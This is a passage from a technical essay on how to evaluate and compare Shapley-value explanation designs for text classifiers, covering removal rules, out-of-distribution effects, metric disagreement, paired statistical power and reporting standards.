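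The correlation between the importance scores and the size of these effects was 0.279 for SHAP, 0.278 for one gradient method and 0.197 for the other. None of the methods reliably predicted the direction of the effects. SHAP and the better gradient method scored almost the same, but both were only weakly correlated with the size of the effects in GPT-2. The correlations may be low partly because the attributions explained the small network's predictions, while the interventions measured GPT-2's choice of words. Still, the study shows why agreement between methods needs to be checked against evidence that doesn't come from those methods.

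A tie also lets someone choose between the designs for other reasons. Diehl and Wilson show that someone assigning values to training data can easily search among defensible value functions for one that favours particular contributors. The same could happen with text. In Lu's film review, "movies" ranks second with conditional replacement and sixth with random replacement, yet both designs get the same score at *k* = 1. A developer who wanted a word to look unimportant could choose the design that ranks it lower, and no one could object to that choice on the basis of the faithfulness score.

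## When faithfulness scores mislead

Comprehensiveness counts every fall in probability as lost evidence. But a classifier may also react to the altered text itself, because its training data contained no reviews with missing words or rows of mask tokens. A difference in scores between two designs can then have little to do with faithfulness.

### Unnatural inputs

Masking words can make an input out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. Suppose masking the three words with the highest Shapley values in a positive review lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.40. The classifier may have relied on those words, or it may give about 0.40 to any review with three mask tokens.

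Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) state the objection more carefully in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They point out that in any one trained classifier, replacing the words clearly caused the fall. Asking how the classifier would have responded if masked texts were familiar means asking about a different classifier. The problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, while its response to an unfamiliar text also depends on its random starting weights and training settings.

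One example is a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Because each input is one word, masking it always leaves a lone mask token, so every importance score depends on the model's output for that token. The dictionary contains no mask tokens, so the model was never trained to give any particular output for one.

Hase and colleagues measured how much each removal rule disturbs a classifier. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2 and SNLI, with ten random seeds each, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the fall in accuracy. Every rule removed the same tokens, so any difference came from the rule. Attention masking and mask tokens reduced accuracy the least. For BERT on SST-2, replacing the tokens' embeddings with zeros reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. For RoBERTa on SST-2, deleting the tokens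 reduced it by up to 4.72 points more than attention masking did.

Averaging over replacements from a language model regularly scored more than ten points worse than the best rule, although it produces the most natural-looking texts. The gap may be due more to the measure than to the rule, because a replacement word can carry sentiment of its own, which lowers accuracy even if the text looks ordinary to the classifier.

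Hase and colleagues then trained new BERT models on the original texts together with copies that kept only 5% to 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Accuracy on altered texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal rules almost vanished. The faithfulness scores changed too, as these results for SNLI show:

| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, with altered texts | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, with altered texts |
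|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.200 | 0.271 | 0.822 | 0.753 |
| Anchors | 0.119 | 0.310 | 0.557 | 0.489 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.438 | 0.329 | 0.340 | 0.432 |
| Search for the best score | −0.017 | 0.142 | 0.880 | 0.862 |

Anchors looks for a small set of words that preserves the prediction when the others change. It had better sufficiency than LIME on the ordinary classifier but worse sufficiency on the classifier with extra training. The search found words that, on their own, made the ordinary classifier slightly more confident than the full text did, but it could no longer do this after the extra training. Hase and colleagues infer that word sets that push a classifier's confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find when the altered texts are unfamiliar. However, the two classifiers are different models, so both their explanations and their responses to the test differ.

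### When the test and the explanation share a removal rule

A test that removes words the same way an explanation did favors that explanation. Leave-one-out, which scores each word by the effect of removing it alone, is a simple example. Suppose that in "slow confusing film", deleting "slow" lowers the probability of the negative class from 0.95 to 0.90 and deleting "confusing" lowers it to 0.70, but replacing them with mask tokens lowers it to 0.60 and 0.75, respectively. Leave-one-out then ranks "confusing" first if it deletes words and "slow" first if it masks them. A test that measures the drop in probability after removing the top-ranked word will favor the first ranking if it deletes the word and the second if it masks it.

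| Leave-one-out computed with | Top word | Comprehensiveness, deletion test | Comprehensiveness, mask test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | confusing | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Mask tokens | slow | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Each version does better in the test that uses its own rule for removing words, and neither test shows which word matters more in the intact review. The effect should be weaker for Shapley values, because they average over many coalitions. But if the Shapley values and the test use the same removal rule, the text without the top words is one of those coalitions.

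Delaunay computed explanations by deleting words, then scored the same rankings twice, once by deleting the top-ranked words and once by replacing them with mask tokens. The table shows comprehensiveness for the multiple-choice question about patient notes and sufficiency for the yes/no question about e-SNLI sentence pairs, both on Tev1-0.8B.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness, deletion | Comprehensiveness, mask | Sufficiency, deletion | Sufficiency, mask |
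|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.433 | 0.385 | 0.207 | 0.274 |
| LIME | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.222 | 0.252 |
| KernelSHAP, probability | 0.453 | 0.426 | 0.203 | 0.266 |
| KernelSHAP, log-odds | 0.446 | 0.400 | 0.220 | 0.254 |
| Random | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.343 | 0.380 |

With mask tokens, the probability version of KernelSHAP overtakes LIME on comprehensiveness. On sufficiency, LIME moves from last of the four methods to first, and leave-one-out drops from second to last. Some of these changes may be noise, because the gaps are small and the samples contain only 40 notes and 60 sentence pairs. Still, a paper that reported only one of the two rules would have named a different best method depending on which rule it used.

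Replacing words with mask tokens instead of deleting them raised the comprehensiveness of the random rankings for both datasets and both questions, but lowered that of every real explanation. On the e-SNLI multiple-choice question, for example, the random ranking rose from 0.195 to 0.297 and the probability version of KernelSHAP fell from 0.658 to 0.584. Delaunay attributes the lower scores to the models' unfamiliarity with mask tokens. But if unfamiliarity simply lowered the probability, it would raise comprehensiveness for every ranking, as it seems to have done for the random ones. The real explanations may have scored lower because rankings based on deletion lose part of their advantage when the test no longer deletes words.

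### Disagreement among metrics

Switching metrics can also reverse a comparison between explanation methods on the same classifier. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example using the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". The sufficiency metric ranked leave-one-out first and LIME last among four explanation methods, while a metric that counts how many top words must be removed before the predicted class changes ranked LIME first and leave-one-out last.

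The two metrics can disagree because one keeps the top words and the other removes them. Disagreement is a problem when a paper uses one of them to name the most faithful method.

To choose among six metrics, Chan and colleagues measured how often each one ranked a real explanation above random scores, using 8,000 pairs for each dataset and classifier. The table gives the averages for BERT over three datasets, along with the average number of model calls each metric needs.

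| Metric | Prefers the real explanation | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 5 |
| Correlation of word scores with the probability as words are added | 73.3% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the class changes | 67.6% | 39 |
| Correlation of word scores with the effect of removing each word | 66.9% | 87 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the class | 8.1% | 1 |

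The last metric does so badly because removing one word rarely changes the predicted class, so both explanations usually get the same score. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did best and need few model calls.

This is a reasonable choice among the six, but the test assumes that real explanations are more faithful than random ones. It may also favour removal metrics, because two of the explanation methods, LIME and leave-one-out, also work by removing words.

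Metrics for image classifiers disagree too. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, scored nine explanation methods and three dummy methods, such as random maps, on 2,000 images per dataset. No two faithfulness metrics correlated significantly on every model and dataset. With only 12 methods to rank, a moderate correlation could easily miss significance, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, concluded that no single metric is sufficient for all tasks and applications.

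### Raising the score without improving the explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far a removal score can drift from what it is supposed to measure. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. They put a wrapper around a BERT classifier that works as follows:

1. A second BERT model, the detector, judges whether the input is an ordinary text, only the top words of an explanation, or a text without its top words.
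2. For an ordinary text, the wrapper returns the original classifier's output.
3. For top words alone, it gives the predicted class a probability of 1.
4. For a text without its top words, it gives that class a probability of 0.

The detector was right 85% to 94% of the time on film reviews. Predictions for the real reviews kept the same F1 score, 92.4, and the explanations stayed the same, but comprehensiveness rose sharply:

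| Explanation (top 10% of tokens) | Original classifier | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the wrapper, random explanations scored higher than LIME did on the original classifier. Comprehensiveness can therefore depend almost entirely on how a classifier treats texts that no user would enter, so a higher score for one classifier than for another doesn't show that its explanations are better. Nobody would add such a wrapper by accident, and the trick can't be used when every design explains the same unmodified model.

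Even when the classifier is fixed, one can choose words for an explanation because they score well. Hase and colleagues tried random sets of words and kept the set with the best score. With the same number of model calls, this random search achieved better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons. Whether the chosen words are better explanations depends on whether one accepts the score as a definition of quality, as Zhou and Shah do.

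Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, which uses a separate model to judge explanations. This model is trained on randomly masked texts with their correct labels, so masked inputs resemble its training data. It then predicts the label from the explanation's words alone. EVAL-X is meant to catch explanations that merely encode the predicted label, for example by selecting a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative".

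They passed this check by picking the words in each review that were most typical of the predicted class in the training data. This method uses no information about the classifier except its predicted label. EVAL-X recovered the correct label 83.7% of the time from ten words per review and 92.4% of the time from 100 words, compared with the classifier's accuracy of 92.5% on full reviews. An explanation that lists stereotypical words can therefore still score well even when the evaluator is familiar with gaps in the text.

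### Training the classifier on masked texts

One early approach retrained the classifier on texts with their top-ranked words removed, so that such texts would resemble its training data. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, object that retraining takes a lot of computation, can leak the correct label, and means that the test measures a different model from the one that needs explaining.

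Their alternative, masked fine-tuning, prepares the classifier once, before anyone explains its predictions. It leaves half of every training batch intact. For each text in the other half, it picks a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the tokens at random. This extends Hase and colleagues' approach, which used four fixed rates.

Madsen and colleagues tested masked fine-tuning with RoBERTa on 16 datasets and found no loss of performance on ordinary texts. They also tested the models on fully masked texts, where the only remaining clue is length. A classifier should then do at least as well as one that always guesses the most common class. The models met this standard after masked fine-tuning but not after ordinary fine-tuning.

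A statistical test compared the network's internal activations on partly masked texts with those on masked validation texts to check whether they were unusual. When words were masked according to an explanation, only masked fine-tuning consistently kept the activations within the normal range. Such a test can detect unfamiliar inputs but cannot prove that all inputs are familiar.

The method needs roughly twice as many training epochs, and some runs of the larger RoBERTa model failed to converge on two synthetic datasets. A bigger limitation is that it can't assess a classifier already in use unless the owner is willing to replace it. It also relies on the model having learned to handle mask tokens in pretraining, so it can't be applied directly to decoders.

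Training on masked inputs also gives the classifier new behaviour. If a model relies on only one of two words that always occur together, masking that word during training can teach the model to use the other. A Shapley explanation with mask tokens would then credit the second word, even if it has no effect on the output when both are present. That credit is correct for the new classifier, but the same problem arises with conditional replacement, which splits credit between correlated inputs.

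Masked fine-tuning does not remove the circularity either. Madsen and colleagues masked the top tokens step by step, recomputed the explanation each time, and measured how far performance fell below its level under random masking. On SST-2, the average gap was 51.6 points for leave-one-out and 31.8 for integrated gradients. They expected this because leave-one-out uses masks and therefore benefits from the training. Its explanations may be more faithful to this classifier, but the result could also arise because the test favours explanations that use masks. Keeping the sign of the scores mattered even more, as leave-one-out's average gap fell to 16.6 points when it ranked words by absolute value.

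### Partial removal and fluent replacement

Zhao and Aletras' soft metrics zero part of each token's representation, in proportion to its importance, instead of removing whole words. This makes the test less abrupt, but partly zeroed embeddings are also absent from a classifier's ordinary training. Replacing whole embeddings with zeros was one of the more disruptive rules in Hase and colleagues' experiment, so zeroing part of them may be disruptive too.

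Soft removal also requires repeated random draws to get a stable score and access to the model's embeddings, which a commercial service may not provide. The evaluator must also fix the scale of the importance scores. Otherwise, an explanation that gave every word a score of 1 would do very well on both tests, because the comprehensiveness test would erase the whole text and the sufficiency test would keep all of it.

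Fluent replacement instead keeps the altered text readable. LIME-LLM, which Mihaila and colleagues introduced in 2026, computes its explanation from altered versions of the text written by a language model. Delaunay notes that this reduces the problem of unnatural inputs but requires extra text generation and makes the results vary between runs. An evaluator could generate altered texts for the faithfulness test in the same way and store them, so as to test every design on the same texts.

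Fluent replacements are a problem because a fluent sentence always contains some evidence. For example, Harbecke and Alt's method replaced "forced" with words like "warm". Averaging over many replacements makes the result depend less on any single word, but a language model may still choose words with a particular sentiment more often. A test with fluent replacements may also favour conditional Shapley designs, especially if the same language model supplies the words for both the test and the explanation. In 2025, Palikhe and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear how to choose a removal rule for SHAP on text.

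### The case for removal tests

Defenders of removal tests can cite Hase and colleagues' own observation that the cause of a fall in probability is not in doubt. If deleting "confusing" lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.70, the deletion caused that drop for this classifier and this input. This may be exactly what someone needs to know if they are studying how the classifier handles incomplete or garbled text. It is doubtful, however, that the drop also shows what the classifier relies on when the text is intact.

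A random ranking that removes the same number of words helps test whether gaps in the text caused the drop in probability, because it leaves just as many gaps. If removing words in the explanation's order lowers the probability much further, the number of gaps can't be the reason. On Delaunay's patient notes, random rankings scored 0.111 with mask tokens, while every explanation method scored at least 0.385. The comparison is less useful for small differences between designs, because some gaps make a text more unusual than others, as when deleting a verb makes a sentence ungrammatical but deleting an adjective would not.

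The defenders' best evidence is a result that holds under several removal rules. In Delaunay's tests, LIME and both versions of KernelSHAP had higher comprehensiveness than leave-one-out for both datasets and both questions, whether the test used deletion or mask tokens. In all four cases, the order of the two KernelSHAP versions was also the same under both rules, but the size of the gap between them changed. On the e-SNLI yes/no question, the probability version led by 0.066 under one rule and 0.011 under the other. The direction of a difference may be more trustworthy than its size, although four matches out of four would happen by chance one time in 16.

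Agreement between faithfulness scores is stronger evidence when the rules for removing words differ more. Deletion, padding and mask tokens all leave the text with a missing word, and in RoBERTa deletion and padding can be equivalent. Fluent replacement keeps the sentence complete, but the new words can themselves affect the prediction. If a word ranking scores well under both deletion and fluent replacement, neither broken grammar nor the sentiment of the new words can easily explain the result.

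## Setting up a comparison that can tell designs apart

To compare two Shapley designs, an evaluator has to keep everything else the same and test enough texts to detect the smallest difference that matters. The steps below start with quick checks that can show it is too early to score the designs.

### Changing one choice at a time

The two designs should differ in only one of the four choices: units, output scale, removal rule or weighting. To study two choices, an evaluator can test every combination, as Lu did by running random and conditional replacement with and without reweighting. On 20 Newsgroups, switching from conditional to random replacement lowered comprehensiveness by 0.060, and adding reweighting then raised it by 0.231. An evaluator who compared only ordinary conditional replacement with reweighted random replacement would see a gain of 0.171 and might credit it to random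 replacement.

Changing the units also changes what "the top 20%" means. If one design scores tokens and the other scores words, the evaluator can add up the token scores within each word and remove whole words for both designs.

### Fixing the estimator and checking the totals

Both designs should use the same estimator, the same number of model calls and, where possible, the same random orders or coalitions, as in Delaunay's comparison of output scales.

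*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) applied this principle to eight Shapley variants on tabular data about credit, income, maternal health and fraud. The variants differ in what replaces an absent feature, such as zero, the average, a random value from the data or a value that fits the kept features. Software packages often compute such variants with different algorithms, so a gap between two variants may come from the algorithms rather than the replacement rules. To avoid this, the study used an amortised explainer for every variant, with the same network design, training procedure and number of sampled coalitions, and changed only the replacement rule.

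However, the explainers learned some variants better than others. When checked against KernelSHAP with many samples, the explainer found the right top feature 90% of the time when zero replaced absent features, but only 63% of the time with conditional replacement and 53% for a variant based on counterfactuals, which are altered cases that lead the model to a different output. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues attribute the differences between variants to their definitions rather than to approximation. This is hard to accept for conditional replacement, because the explainer got the top feature wrong more than a third of the time.

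An equal budget therefore does not guarantee equal precision. The evaluator should measure each design's precision separately and give the noisier design more model calls until the two are similarly precise.

The next check is whether each text's Shapley values add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the full and empty texts, a property called efficiency. KernelSHAP and standard permutation sampling both ensure this, so a mismatch points to a bug, such as reading the probability of the wrong class. The individual values can still be inaccurate even if their total is correct.

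Lu's algorithm draws separate orders for each word, so its totals are only approximately right even without reweighting. If 20 words have independent errors of about 0.01 each, the total will typically be off by about 0.045. A much larger mismatch, or one that goes in the same direction on most texts, suggests that there is a fault or that the method's scores are not Shapley values.

### Comparing the top-*k* sets before scoring

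The scores depend only on the top-*k* sets, so the evaluator should check how often these sets differ before running any removal test. Two useful measures are the fraction of texts with identical sets and the Jaccard index, which is the number of words the two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two sets of four words that share three have an index of 3/5, or 0.6.

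The evaluator should also compute the same measures for two runs of one design with different seeds. If two designs overlap about as much as two runs of the same design, their differences may be only sampling noise. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) measured this noise in *More Than Words* by running SHAP ten times on each text and comparing the top 25% of the rankings. For BERT on IMDB reviews, the median overlap between runs was 62 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens. Since overlap cannot exceed 100%, the median for tokens was at most 38%, even though each run used more than 2,000 coalitions. At that budget, two designs would appear to disagree on long reviews even if their exact values were the same.

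Suppose the noise is small and two designs have the same top-*k* set on 90% of texts. The difference in score on those texts is then exactly zero. If comprehensiveness differs by 0.10 on average on the remaining texts, the overall difference is

$$0.9\times 0+0.1\times 0.10=0.01.$$

The choice of design makes a clear difference on one text in ten, even though the overall average of 0.01 looks like a tie. The evaluator should publish both numbers.

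### How many texts the test needs

A comparison on the same texts gives one difference per text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing these paired differences and gives a formula for the number of texts. If the scores have no sampling noise, it is

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,s^2}{\delta^2},$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the paired differences and δ is the smallest average difference worth detecting. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84. If *s* is 0.10 and δ is 0.01, the test needs 785 texts.

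| Standard deviation of the differences | Texts to detect 0.01 | Texts to detect 0.02 | Texts to detect 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 785 | 197 | 32 |
| 0.20 | 3,140 | 785 | 126 |
| 0.30 | 7,064 | 1,766 | 283 |

The assumed standard deviation of 0.10 may be too low. When one design's top words overturn a prediction and the other's don't, the difference on that text is close to 1 or −1. If this happens on 1% of texts, about equally often in each direction, the standard deviation is 0.10. At 5% it is 0.22, and detecting an average difference of 0.01 takes about 3,900 texts. A small pilot study can provide a realistic figure.

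Leaving out the texts where the top-*k* sets agree saves model calls but hardly reduces the number of texts needed. In the 90% example, a standard deviation of 0.10 across all texts implies a standard deviation of about 0.30 across the texts where the sets differ. Detecting a difference of 0.10 on those texts requires 72 of them, and finding 72 requires searching about 720 texts.

Testing both designs on the same texts matters much more. Suppose each design's scores have a standard deviation of 0.40 across texts, and the two designs' scores have a correlation of 0.97. Detecting a difference of 0.01 then takes about 750 texts if both designs explain the same ones, but about 25,000 per design if they explain different ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) generally recommends such paired comparisons because they add statistical power without requiring more data.

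*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns of a common mistake in this calculation. Some power calculators base the sample size on the variance of one set of scores. Users then multiply that size by 1 minus the correlation to account for pairing. The result is half of what they need, because the variance of a difference includes the variance of both sets. In the example, they would test about 380 texts instead of 750.

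The formula also assumes that the texts are independent. Several SNLI pairs may share a first sentence, for instance, and their results may be similar. Miller recommends standard errors that account for such groups. On one reading test, these were three times as large as the ordinary ones. Repeated runs don't add independent texts, so five runs on 700 texts still give only 700 independent differences. The evaluator should average the runs for each text before applying the formula.

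### Scoring the designs

Before scoring, the evaluator should choose one main score, one value of *k* (or an average over several) and the smallest difference that matters. Three scores, five values of *k* and two removal rules give 30 possible tests. If the designs were equally good on all of them, an average of 1.5 tests would be significant at the 5% level.

The test should use at least two removal rules, because a classifier's reaction to one kind of altered text can decide the result. At least one should be a rule that neither design uses. Deletion and padding may be effectively the same rule for RoBERTa, so deletion and fluent replacement make a better pair. The evaluator computes the average paired difference and its 95% confidence interval separately for each rule.

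It also helps to compare a design with a second run of itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model. For Shapley designs, the average difference between the two runs should be close to zero. If it is as large as the gap between the two designs, the estimates are too noisy to tell the designs apart.

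### Adding cases with a known answer

A removal test can show that two designs score differently, but it provides no independent record of which words the classifier used. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created such a record by planting rules in text data. They inserted tokens that appeared nowhere else and set the labels to match. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In the others, the label depended on whether two tokens were both present, or on their order.

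They trained one model on a mixture of original and planted texts, and another on the original texts alone. The first classified at least 99.7% of new planted texts correctly, while the second got 50%, no better than chance. The rest of the text therefore did not reveal the label, so the first model must have used the planted tokens. Without such a check, the "known" answer may be wrong, because a model can classify well without learning the intended features, as *AttributionLab* (2023) points out.

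Bastings and colleagues scored each ranking in two ways. Precision is the share of the top *k* tokens that are planted, where *k* is the number of planted tokens. The second score is the position of the last planted token in the ranking. If the two planted tokens rank first and ninth, precision is 0.5 and the second score is 9.

Shortcuts already in the data can lower these scores unfairly. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) also planted shortcuts in film reviews, and in a review without a planted word, one attribution method gave the highest score to the "10" in "Rating: 4/10". A classifier may well rely on such ratings, so the evaluator should remove them before planting shortcuts.

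The planted rule should be one that should make the designs disagree, since almost any method can find a single decisive word. To compare random and conditional replacement, an evaluator could recreate Janzing and colleagues' example in text, with two words that always occur together and a classifier that uses only the first. The evaluator should state before the test that the correct explanation gives the first word all the credit. *AttributionLab* recommends designing the network as well as the data for this reason, but cautions that testing only designed networks could bias the evaluation, so trained models with planted rules are still useful.

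### Changing the classifier is a different experiment

Some studies keep the explanation method fixed and examine whether a new way of training the classifier makes explanations more faithful. That question needs a separate test because faithfulness scores also depend on how the model combines its features.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two models that each add up four weighted features. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Removing the features from most to least important lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 after each step, an average of 0.75. For the second model the average is 0.90. Both explanations are perfectly faithful, but the second scores better because its model relies mainly on one feature.

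Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the lowest and highest scores that any ranking could get for each model and text, then measuring where the explanation's score falls between them. Both explanations in the example then get the maximum score of 1. The correction matters because the highest possible comprehensiveness on short Yelp reviews was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. The correction often changed which model ranked as more faithful, but it mostly preserved the ranking of explanation methods within a model, so an evaluator comparing designs on one classifier can usually skip it.

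*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) shows why this matters, and why the number of random seeds does too. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag trained a version of BERT for legal text to predict which human-rights articles a case involved. They also trained a "debiased" version with a penalty that pushed apart the model's representations of opposite words, which was meant to weaken stereotypes about how warm and competent groups of people are. A control version used the same words in randomly shuffled pairs. They repeated the training with five random seeds and computed SHAP values for 200 documents.

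| Training method | SHAP sufficiency at *k* = 5%, ordinary model | SHAP sufficiency at *k* = 5%, with the penalty | Seeds in which it worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiasing | 0.128 | 0.170 | 5 of 5 |
| Shuffled pairs | 0.123 | 0.162 | 5 of 5 |

The debiasing did not make predictions measurably fairer. The shuffled pairs worsened sufficiency by almost as much, so the harm to sufficiency seems to come from this kind of penalty in general.

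Five seeds are too few for a signed-rank test, a common test for paired results, to reach the 5% level. If each seed were equally likely to favour either model, there would be 32 equally likely patterns of wins and losses, two of them unanimous, so the two-sided *p*-value cannot be lower than 2/32, or 0.0625. Testing more documents does not change this limit, but a sixth seed lowers it to 0.031. El Kacemi and colleagues therefore reported the direction of the difference for every seed instead of relying on a *p*-value. Their results also show that a single seed can mislead. Debiasing raised the classifier's F1 score by 0.014 with the first seed but lowered it by 0.014 on average across all five.

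These seeds control classifier training, so varying them shows whether an effect recurs in newly trained models. Varying the Shapley estimator's seed shows only how much the explanations of one model change between runs.

Sufficiency scores, where lower is better, rose consistently after debiasing, but this doesn't establish that the explanations became less faithful. For the ordinary model, sufficiency was about 0.13 whether the test kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the tokens, although a good ranking should normally reproduce the prediction better as the test keeps more of its top tokens. El Kacemi and colleagues used only 128 coalitions for documents of up to 512 tokens, so the rankings were probably very noisy. The penalty may also have changed how the model reacts to documents that are almost entirely mask tokens. Integrated gradients, a second explanation method, also had worse sufficiency after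 debiasing, but its test used the same masks. Scoring random rankings on both models and applying Edin and colleagues' correction would help separate these possibilities.

### Testing whether the difference matters to people

A difference in faithfulness scores may not affect the people who use the explanations. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested this with 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 3,735 cases in total. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and usually a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. They decided whether the case was risky, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The display was the same for all eight variants.

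The variant affected how clear the explanations seemed. The odds of a "clear" rating were 52% above average when each absent feature got an independent random value from the data, and 43% below average when absent features became zero. Conditional replacement raised people's odds of higher confidence by 58% compared with no explanation, but no variant reliably improved their accuracy.

Better scores on the automatic measures, including deletion and insertion tests of faithfulness, were not associated with greater clarity or confidence. The researchers did not test whether these measures predicted accuracy. The variant with the highest clarity multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.19, but the 95% confidence interval was roughly 0.8 to 1.7, so the variant could have usefully improved accuracy or somewhat reduced it.

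An experiment on text can use the same method, with one estimator, a fixed display, a condition without explanations, and separate measures of accuracy and confidence. The variants may rank differently, though, because a table column has a natural average and a fixed meaning, while a word has no average and its meaning depends on the sentence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also caution that results may differ for language.

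The limited evidence from text also gives no reason to assume that explanations improve decisions. Zafar and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of IMDB reviews, and used a power calculation to set the number of responses. Accuracy was 87% without highlights, 84% when the most important sentences were highlighted and 80% when the most important tokens were. The study compared units of explanation, so it doesn't show whether removal rules or output scales would make a similar difference.

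### What to publish

Readers can judge a comparison of Shapley designs if its authors state:

- the classifier, the prompt if there is one, and which texts they explained
- the units, output scale, removal rule and weighting of each design, and the one choice that differs
- the estimator, the number of model calls per text, and how closely repeated runs of each design agree
- how far the values' totals are from the required ones
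- how often the top-*k* sets differ, and the score difference on those texts alone
- the removal rules, values of *k*, rounding and averaging in the test, along with the score of a random ranking
- the number of texts and seeds, and the average paired difference with its confidence interval
- the smallest difference that matters, chosen in advance, and the results on planted rules.

The confidence interval then determines the wording. Suppose the authors decided beforehand that differences in comprehensiveness below 0.02 don't matter.

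| 95% interval for design A minus design B | Wording |
|---|---|
| 0.025 to 0.055 | A scores better than B |
| −0.008 to 0.012 | A and B are tied to within 0.02 |
| 0.004 to 0.016 | A scores slightly better, but the two are tied to within 0.02 |
| −0.015 to 0.055 | A and B are not distinguishable by this test |

Researchers need more evidence to call two designs tied than the absence of a significant difference. If the true difference is zero and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, they need about 1,050 texts for an 80% chance that the confidence interval for the mean difference falls within ±0.01. If they call one design better, they should state which score and removal rule they used. To call it more faithful, they also need support from tests with planted rules.

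The wording of a conclusion can depend on the standard deviation of the paired differences, which papers often leave out. In Lu's comparison of random and conditional replacement on SNIPS, the difference in comprehensiveness was 0.011 over 700 requests, but the margins of error cover only repeated runs on the same requests. If the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.10, the interval would be about 0.004 to 0.019, and the two designs would be tied to within 0.02. With a standard deviation of 0.30, the interval would be about −0.011 to 0.034, and this test could not distinguish them.
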